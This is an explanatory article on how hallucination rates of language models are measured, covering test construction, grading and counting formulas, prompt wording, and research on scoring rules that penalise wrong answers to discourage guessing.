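# Measuring hallucination rates in deployed language models and why reported figures diverge

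## What a hallucination rate is and how it is produced

A hallucination rate is a percentage showing how often a language model presents as fact something that is false or that its source document does not support. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a rate of 1.49% in August 2025 on a public summarization leaderboard run by the company Vectara, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. But in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), human experts read GPT-4o summaries from the same leaderboard and marked hallucinations in 39% to 66% of them, depending on which kinds counted.

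The figures could differ without anyone having miscalculated. Vectara's leaderboard uses an automatic detector, while Bao and colleagues used human judges and deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. The version of GPT-4o may also have been different. A hallucination rate depends at least as much on the procedure used to produce it as on the model.

### What counts as a hallucination

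OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a test of short factual questions, describes hallucinations as false outputs or answers unsupported by evidence. This description combines two separate ideas, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality means that an answer agrees with facts about the world, while faithfulness means that it agrees with a text the model received, whether or not that text is true.

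Suppose a newspaper article reports an accident on Mount Everest without giving the mountain's height, and a model's summary of the article adds that Everest is 8,849 metres high. The summary passes a test of factuality because the height is correct, but it fails a strict test of faithfulness because the height is not in the article. The reverse also happens. If the article gives the height as 8,000 metres and the summary repeats the mistake, the summary is faithful but false. "Hallucination" covers both failures, and each test defines the word differently.

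Models can rank differently depending on which hallucinations are counted. Bao and colleagues sorted hallucinations in summaries into three groups. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradicted the passage or added something that was neither in the passage nor true. "Benign" ones went beyond the passage but were supported by general knowledge or common sense, and "questionable" ones were those that readers might not agree were hallucinations. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 49% and ranked fourth of ten models. When all three groups counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh, because the worst fault in about a fifth of its summaries was a benign addition, which some readers may want.

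Some published rates probably measure false claims a model makes about itself, rather than errors about the world or a source text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, lists a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The page does not define the benchmark, but the figure appears in a table of alignment results. The accompanying text also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is roughly the ratio of the two rates. The benchmark therefore most likely counts the model's false claims about what it can do. The Next Web (2026) reported the drop simply as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate", which readers would naturally take to mean errors of fact in general.

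### From question to percentage

To produce a rate, a tester chooses the items, writes the prompt, allows or forbids search, sets the sampling, collects the responses, grades them, counts the failures and divides by a total. Competent testers can make different choices at each step. As an invented example, suppose the mayor cut the ribbon on Marrowby Bridge in November 1931 and the first cars crossed in March 1932. Two careful testers, Ruth and Paul, want to know whether a model hallucinates when asked "In what year did Marrowby Bridge open?"

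Each test question needs a reference answer, the answer that will be counted as correct. Ruth consults a local history website and writes down 1932. Paul finds both dates and throws the question out as ambiguous. OpenAI tried to keep questions like this out of SimpleQA. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered it without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. The Marrowby Bridge question would pass this check if both trainers happened to use the history website. A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions and disagreed with the reference answer 5.6% of the time. OpenAI traced half of those disagreements to real faults in the questions, such as websites that contradict each other, and estimated the error rate of the whole set at about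 3%. Suppose Paul relents and both testers use 1932.

The prompt also affects the measured rate. Ruth instructs the model to say when it does not know the answer, while Paul asks for its best guess. A model that has learned little about the bridge may decline to answer Ruth but tell Paul "1931", in which case Paul records a hallucination and Ruth does not.

Letting a model search the web changes what a test measures. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search or documents, so a wrong year reflects what it retained from training. With search switched on, the model may open the history website or a newspaper archive from 1931, and the result also depends on the search engine. OpenAI ran its SimpleQA comparison without browsing. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), a set of four tests, includes one in which models may search the web. Every model in that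 test gets the same search tool, so that differences between search engines don't affect the comparison.

Even with the same prompt and no search, the model may answer 1932 on one run and 1931 on the next, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Sampling settings control how much randomness it uses, and a related setting, reasoning effort, controls how much it works through a problem before answering. In its work on SimpleQA, OpenAI asked models the same question 100 times and found that answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be correct. If Ruth and Paul each ask only once, Ruth may get a correct answer and Paul a wrong one from the same model.

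A published hallucination rate can move without any announced change to the model, as Astra's did at launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. The early copies gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, a copy from about two hours later gave 2%, and by the following evening the page was back at 4.2%. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact saved copy of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It did not say which of these caused the change. Noise of a few points is nearly as large as a 4.2% rate itself. Forlini also quotes OpenAI's disclaimer that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which is hard to interpret for a test on which a lower number is better. Two Stanford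 researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that OpenAI had not given the number of test items, without which an outsider cannot work out how much of the change chance could explain.

When collecting responses, the tester has to decide what to do if no usable answer arrives, which may happen because a safety filter blocks a question or a connection fails. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of health questions for the Astra launch page, it used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, as a fallback wherever Anthropic's system refused. This reasonably approximates what a customer might receive, but it also means that some of the answers behind Fable's score came from Opus.

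Suppose the response about the bridge is "Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931, although some sources give 1932." A grader, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model, then decides whether the response is correct or supported. In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model compares the response with the reference answer and labels the response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A response that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if it hedges. In OpenAI's example, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A response that correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds a tentative guess that van Dijk also scored is labeled "incorrect".

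Ruth applies the SimpleQA rule and records a hallucination. Paul, who remembers the two dates, thinks the response is more informative than the reference answer and marks it correct. Each can defend their verdict on the same response. Experts also disagree. Most of the people who graded summaries for Bao and colleagues specialised in detecting hallucinations, yet when they worked independently, a standard measure of their agreement fell as low as 0, the level expected by chance. Their agreement rose considerably after discussion in a second round.

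The last step is to calculate the rate, which also involves choices. Ruth might divide the wrong answers by all the questions, and Paul by only the questions that the model tried to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from a firm that compares AI models, leaves fully correct answers out of the denominator. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. The sentence about the bridge contains two claims, so a tester can count it as one response or as two statements.

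### The main kinds of test

- Closed-book tests of short questions ask for one fact from memory, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, an example from Google DeepMind's suite.
- Search tests let the model look things up, and the same suite has one question that requires the birth years of three Olympic boxers and then their sum.
- Summary tests supply a document and check whether the summary is faithful to it.
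- Image tests ask for facts about a picture, such as the genus of an insect in a photograph.
- Long-answer tests break a biography or an explanation into single claims and check each one.
- Citation tests check whether the sources that an AI search tool links to support the sentences that cite them.
- Reference tests ask a model for academic literature and count the works that do not exist.
- Tests of products in use start from the questions people really put to a chatbot, with whatever search and settings the product has.

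### Hard questions and ordinary use

Many of these tests deliberately include hard questions. OpenAI required most SimpleQA questions to be ones that either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 got wrong, so GPT-4o's score of under 40% is unsurprising. Google DeepMind designed its search test to be difficult even for a model with web access. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) called them difficult, and in November 2025 the leading models gave correct answers only slightly more often than incorrect ones.

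Testers have good reason to use hard tests, because on an easy one the models' rates bunch together near zero and the ranking means little. On Vectara's leaderboard, as reported by TechRadar, GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% and GPT-4o 1.49%, a gap of about one summary in a thousand. Vectara has since launched a new leaderboard with a larger and harder set of documents. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis similarly removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most models' overall scores fell, which the firm attributes to the change in questions and not to the models getting worse.

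A rate from a hard test does not estimate how often an ordinary user meets an error. For example, a new model might answer 300 of 10,000 questions from ordinary users wrongly, a rate of 3%. Suppose a tester then builds a hard test by keeping only the 500 questions that an older model got wrong. The new model fails on 200 of those, and the tester publishes a rate of 40%. Both rates are correct, and they describe the same model giving the same answers. Recovering the 3% from the 40% requires knowing that hard questions made up a twentieth of the original set and that the model made another 100 errors on the rest, but published tests rarely include either number.

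Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. If a tester selects questions because one model failed on them, that model is at a disadvantage against models with different weaknesses. To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues started with passages that included some written to trick models, for example by mixing details about two people in the same profession. They ran five automatic detectors on ten models' summaries of each passage and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Their ranking of the models was close to Vectara's, but they caution that it holds only for these difficult cases.

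Using real conversations does not solve the problem if the tester selects them for errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in production and warns against reading them as production rates. It uses the set to compare Astra with Sol.

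Low rates need the same caution. GPT-4o's 1.49% comes from summaries of passages that Vectara took largely from existing research datasets. In the sample that Bao and colleagues drew from them, the middle half of the passages ran from 106 to 380 words. Neither the 1.49% nor the 39% measures how often a chatbot hallucinates when someone gives it a 40-page contract.

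## How counting rules and declined answers change the rate

After a grader labels every response, the tester still has to choose a formula for the hallucination rate, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number partly correct, i the number incorrect, and a the number declined, in which the model says something like "I don't know".

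- The wrong-answer share is i/(c + p + i + a), the incorrect answers divided by all the questions.
- The error rate among answers is i/(c + p + i), which leaves out the questions the model declined.
- The AA hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), which leaves out the questions the model got fully right.
- The net score is 100(c − i)/(c + p + i + a). It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many questions right as wrong scores 0.

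Artificial Analysis publishes the last two. Jackson and colleagues designed both, and meant the AA rate to measure how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it cannot give the right one.

### How the ranking reverses

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. The questions it didn't get fully right made up 32% of the total, so its AA rate was 22/32, or about 69%.

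Cohere's Command A+ had an AA rate of 14%, the third lowest on the board. Suppose it answered 10% of the questions correctly. It would then have answered 14% of the remaining 90% incorrectly, or about 13% of all questions. The table compares the two models, ignoring partly correct answers.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Command A+ (if 10% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 10% |
| Declined | 10% | 77% |
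| Wrong-answer share | 22% | 13% |
| Error rate among answers | 24% | 56% |
| AA hallucination rate | 69% | 14% |
| Net score | 46 | −3 |

Command A+'s AA rate is about a fifth of Fable's, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's. Its error rate among answers would be higher than Fable's at any accuracy below about 30%, so its exact accuracy matters little here.

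The same reversal appears in older results for which both inputs are public. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that xAI's Grok 4 got 39% of the questions right and had an AA rate of 64%, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had an AA rate of 26%. If we again ignore partly correct answers, Grok 4 got about 50% of the questions it answered wrong, and Haiku got about 58% wrong.

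Someone who acts on a model's answers without checking them should look at the error rate among answers. The AA rate is more useful to someone building a system that can look things up, because a declined answer can prompt the system to search. Jackson and colleagues recommend models like Haiku for such systems.

The AA rate can rise even when a model makes no new mistakes. Suppose Fable learned the answers to the 10% of questions it had not answered, and nothing else changed. It would get 78% right and 22% wrong, and its AA rate would rise from 69% to 100%. In general, if a model has made any errors, replacing a declined answer with an attempt raises its AA rate whether the attempt is right or wrong, because a right answer shrinks the denominator and a wrong one adds to the numerator.

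A model can still do well on every formula. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the November board, 54, and an AA rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but was much better at declining those it would have got wrong.

A model that declined every question would have a wrong-answer share and an AA rate of 0%. Its error rate among answers would be undefined, since it gave none. Its net score would be 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. They acknowledge this weakness in the net score and suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for each wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, putting it ahead of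 the model that declined everything. No model they tested declined more than 58% of the questions.

### What counts as declining

All of these figures also depend on how the grader classifies responses, and the wording of a hedge can decide whether a response counts as a hallucination. One of the examples that Jackson and colleagues give their grader is a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The response begins with a disclaimer that the model isn't aware of who did, then offers Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet as possibilities. Although Ginet is the reference answer, the example labels the response as not attempted because of the disclaimer. In OpenAI's example about the Dutch footballers, by contrast, a tentative wrong guess was enough to make a response incorrect.

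Partly correct answers create a similar problem. In another of Jackson and colleagues' examples, the reference answer for the heating value of a type of coke is 24.8 and the model answers 25. This is graded as partly correct, so it counts in the denominator of the AA rate but not in the numerator. A tester with only two labels, right and wrong, would probably mark it wrong.

The method of detecting declined answers can make an even larger difference. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared a language-model grader that judged the whole reply with a simple rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For one model, the grader counted 20% of replies as declined and the rule counted 1%. In an independent check of a random sample of replies from the main experiment, the grader's labels matched human-reviewed labels 97% of the time, and the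 rule's matched 84% of the time.

### Counting claims or whole responses

For longer answers, the tester also has to choose between a claim-level rate, the share of individual statements that are false or unsupported, and a response-level rate, the share of whole responses with at least one such statement. Suppose that each response contains k claims and that each claim is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. All k claims are right with probability (1 − q)^k, so the response-level rate is

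1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 1% of claims are wrong, about 5% of responses with five claims contain an error, compared with 18% of those with 20 claims and 63% of those with 100. A developer could therefore raise a model's response-level rate by making its answers longer, even if each claim stayed as reliable as before.

Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. With 20 claims per response and 1% of all claims wrong, the response-level rate could be as low as 1%, if every faulty response had all 20 claims wrong, or as high as 20%, if no response contained more than one error. The formula gives a figure near the top of that range, so it probably overstates the response-level rate when errors cluster.

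### Two prompts with opposite instructions

How often a model declines depends heavily on what the tester tells it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports results on 1,000 short factual questions that Google selected and corrected from earlier work by OpenAI. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has followed each question with an instruction that begins, "This is a guessing game, not a test. There's no penalty for being wrong", and then asks for the model's single best guess.

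Artificial Analysis gives nearly the opposite instruction. Its prompt tells the model to say so if it does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

Epoch AI chose its wording by testing nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models. Without an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With the new instruction, the average share of declined questions across the models Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

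Without the instruction to guess, Haiku declined 82% of the questions, so neither its accuracy nor its wrong-answer share could exceed 18%. If the instruction made it attempt nearly every question, either figure could rise well above 18%, even though the model would be the same.

The instruction suits Epoch AI's purpose. Epoch AI publishes only the share of questions answered correctly and uses such scores in a general index of AI capabilities, so a cautious model that declined questions it could have answered would look less knowledgeable than it was. But results produced this way are almost useless for judging how willing a model is to admit ignorance. When no model declines, the wrong-answer share equals the error rate among answers. If there are also no partly correct answers, the AA rate is 100% for every model that makes a mistake.

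### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests scored on accuracy alone help explain why models keep guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument covers both where false statements come from and why later training fails to remove them.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns that recur across many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of arbitrary facts a model gets wrong at this stage is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The result holds even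 if everything in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a language model to decline questions it can't answer, but they argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this.

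Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model has a probability r of being right. A guess earns r points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever r is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know." A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to find an answer.

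Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but they suspect that "I don't know" could still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

This part of the argument is mathematically simple and hard to dispute as a claim about test scores. It is less clear how much those scores explain the behaviour of real models, because developers also train on human preferences and run separate tests for hallucination, and the proof cannot show how much weight they give to each.

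OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but almost three times as many incorrectly.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong-answer share | 26% | 75% |
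| Error rate among answers | 54% | 76% |
| AA hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

The last three rows apply the earlier formulas to OpenAI's figures. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gives only two more correct answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost more than about 1/25 of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy-based scoring caused o4-mini to guess.

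Google's preferred score for SimpleQA Verified partly addresses the problem. It is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower value, of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score about 30% and o4-mini about 24%. But the score still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. One more guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model scoring 30% would gain on average from a guess with a 16% chance of being right.

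### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability r of being right, answering earns on average

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when r(1 − t) is greater than (1 − r)t. Multiplying out and cancelling the rt on each side leaves r > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

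A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Marrowby Bridge opened in 1932. With a threshold of 0.5, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a threshold of 0.75, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should decline.

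Other versions of the rule use different points but have the same break-even confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a correct answer, takes away t for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. With a threshold of t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The rule that Moon tested, from a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining.

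Kalai and colleagues care as much about stating the threshold as about the penalty. If tests don't state the threshold, a bold model will do better under a low penalty and a cautious one under a high penalty, so a developer has to guess which to build. If tests do state it, one model could adjust its behaviour to each test. They also want the change made to the main tests that developers already compete on, because they think a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect while most other scores still rewarded guessing.

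By this standard, Epoch AI's prompt is clearer than Artificial Analysis's in one respect, because it explicitly sets the threshold at zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest similar wording for ordinary accuracy tests. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, but Artificial Analysis's prompt states only that declining is better than being wrong, without specifying by how much. A model that is 60% sure should answer to maximise its net score but decline to keep its AA rate low, and the prompt doesn't specify which score matters.

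### Objections to the remedy

A model's confidence may not match its accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule gives a model an incentive to use its confidence correctly but doesn't make that confidence accurate. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only half the time will still give them at a confidence threshold of 0.75.

It is also unclear whether one model can serve every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier, failed attempt to vary the threshold during training. Its developers blamed noise from sampling thresholds across the whole range. Other researchers argued that a model of limited size cannot optimise its behaviour for every penalty at once. If they are right, developers would still have to decide how cautious to make each model, even if every test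 stated its threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do, which varies between tasks and users, so any threshold on a general test is somewhat arbitrary. Their three labels (correct, incorrect and declined) don't distinguish a date that is wrong by one day from one that is wrong by a century. The labels also leave out other ways to express uncertainty, such as omitting a doubtful detail or asking the user a question. Under their framework, a long response with one or more falsehoods can count as a single error, but they note that it would be natural to consider how many it contains.

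### What happened when researchers stated the penalty

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Moon's account of its case study, four frontier models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, which is the direction the remedy requires. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

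Other experiments also found that models respond to stated penalties too weakly or in the wrong places. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models how confident they were and varied the penalty for mistakes. The models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty was far larger than the possible reward. Moon notes that the models scored better when Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards, which suggests that this confidence was a somewhat useful guide to accuracy but the models did not use it when deciding whether to answer.

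In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) modelled how the chance of declining a question depends on the stated threshold, the model's own confidence and the question's difficulty. According to Moon's summary, large models declined more as the threshold rose, and their confidence predicted when they would decline. But GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have answered any question it had more than a 10% chance of getting right. Declining too often lowers the share of questions answered wrongly, even though the model is not following the rule.

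Moon's experiment separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the surrounding words. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' 2026 rule at several thresholds. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself made almost no difference. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the declined share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The share was already too high to rise much, but it also fell without the line, by 5.5 points. Even with no scoring rule, adding the line raised the declined share from 4% to 54%.

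Small changes in wording also affected how often the models declined to answer. When Moon stated the 0.75 threshold as a system of points and penalties, close to the wording in the 2025 paper, the models declined 24% of the questions. With two other paraphrases, they declined 35% and 10%. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, and no threshold, they declined 55%.

The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version broke it on 40%. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might itself have changed a model's confidence.

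In another part of the study, Moon removed the need for a model to estimate its own confidence by giving it the probability that its earlier answer was correct. Moon also showed the model that answer and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. Some of the models may have relied on their own confidence estimates instead of the probability in the prompt, so this doesn't prove that they were unable to apply the rule.

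These results come from short factual questions and from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The four frontier models in the 2026 paper did respond to the threshold, so Moon's near-zero effect may not apply to them. Hallucination rates still need to be read with caution, because a tester could greatly reduce a model's share of wrong answers by adding one line to the prompt. The model would also stop giving many correct answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the models given the extra line answered only 7% of the questions, although they could get 35% to 61% right when told always to guess.

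Training helped somewhat. After Moon trained one model on examples with four different thresholds, it answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when the 0.75 prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the model went back to answering 93%.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The model answered every question and then judged whether each answer was true. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into probabilities, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At 0.5 this kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct, and it scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions. But the method depended on the calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set that included more obscure subjects, it kept too many wrong answers, and at a threshold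 of 0.75 it scored worse than declining every question.

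## Short factual questions answered from memory

The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate, as do the formula and the prompt. OpenAI's SimpleQA, Google's corrected version of it (SimpleQA Verified) and Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience are all closed-book tests of short factual questions. All three were designed to leave out questions that models found easy, but they differ in which models were used to judge difficulty and how the reference answers were checked.

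### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, written by AI trainers under rules set out in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A trainer could not just ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the question had to ask for a city or a company. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, because the answer could otherwise change.

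OpenAI dropped questions if its two trainers disagreed on them, if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or could change, or if all the trainers' sources came from one website.

OpenAI tested each question's difficulty earlier, while the first trainer was still writing it. The trainer read four responses from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from the weaker GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier.

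A question was kept if at least one of four model responses was wrong, which let through some questions that GPT-4 could usually answer. If each response is right with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is 1 − r^4. A question answered correctly half the time therefore passes the filter 94% of the time, and one answered correctly nine times out of ten passes 34% of the time. Responses to the same question are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain how GPT-4o got 38% right on questions chosen because similar models had failed on them.

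Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, which they took as a sign that the questions were hard for leading models generally. Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%, which complicates comparing the two. Claude correctly answered 45% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-4o 38%. The filter may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, or Claude may have been better at choosing which questions to answer.

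### Errors in the reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer counts as hallucinating. To estimate how often reference answers are wrong, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader accepted 94.4% of the answers and rejected 56. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
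|---|---|
| The grader wrongly rejected the third trainer's answer | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was at fault | 28 |

Common faults included ambiguous questions, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to drive or fly. For some questions, reputable websites disagree on the answer, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Others have two right answers, such as the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a particular exhibition, because it was there in both 2014 and 2015.

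OpenAI's estimate of about 3% for the whole set assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer. It would also miss any mistake that all three trainers took from the same web page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

A 3% error rate in the test makes little difference to the score of a model like GPT-4o, which had a wrong-answer share of 61%. It matters more as models improve, because a model that knew every fact in the test and answered every question would still have a wrong-answer share of about 3%.

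### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) report more problems with SimpleQA. They found that 119 of the questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that knew nothing about these municipalities could lose almost three percentage points for one gap in its knowledge. Almost a third of all the answers were dates.

Haas and colleagues cut the set down in stages. After each stage they scored Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, using the harmonic mean described earlier.

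| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
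| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of answers to numeric questions | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts dealt with repetition. Haas and colleagues looked for questions with similar meanings by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each question's meaning. They then compared the questions' wording and reviewed the closest matches by hand.

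The fourth cut removed 809 questions because their sources included websites that use a standard file, robots.txt, to limit what AI companies may collect. The remaining questions therefore mostly cover facts from websites without such limits, and a model may do worse on facts found only on restricted sites. Balancing the set then reduced the share of date questions, which is now 22% according to Epoch AI.

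Haas and colleagues also made the set harder through the questions they kept. When several questions shared a source or were similar, they preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. They used the same three models to choose which questions to keep when balancing the set.

The next two cuts removed questions with unreliable answers. Haas and colleagues at Google looked for conflicts using models with web search and SimpleQA's original sources. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer, and 44 numeric questions on which the sources differed too much. These 145 questions were 12% of the 1,218 that remained before the two cuts. OpenAI's estimate of 3% implies about 130 faulty questions in the whole of SimpleQA, fewer than Haas and colleagues removed from less than a third of it.

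The two teams may have had different standards for handling conflicts between sources. The preference for hard questions probably contributed too, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks hard when correct answers to it are marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and a tester keeps only the questions that three strong models all fail. If this removes three quarters of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones, about 273 questions remain, and the faulty share rises from 3% to 11%.

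Accepting a range of numeric answers raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points without removing any questions. SimpleQA's reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. The original rule counted an answer of 2,111,532 as wrong, though it was off by only 46. The new rule accepts anything within about 5%. Small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, generally still have to match exactly.

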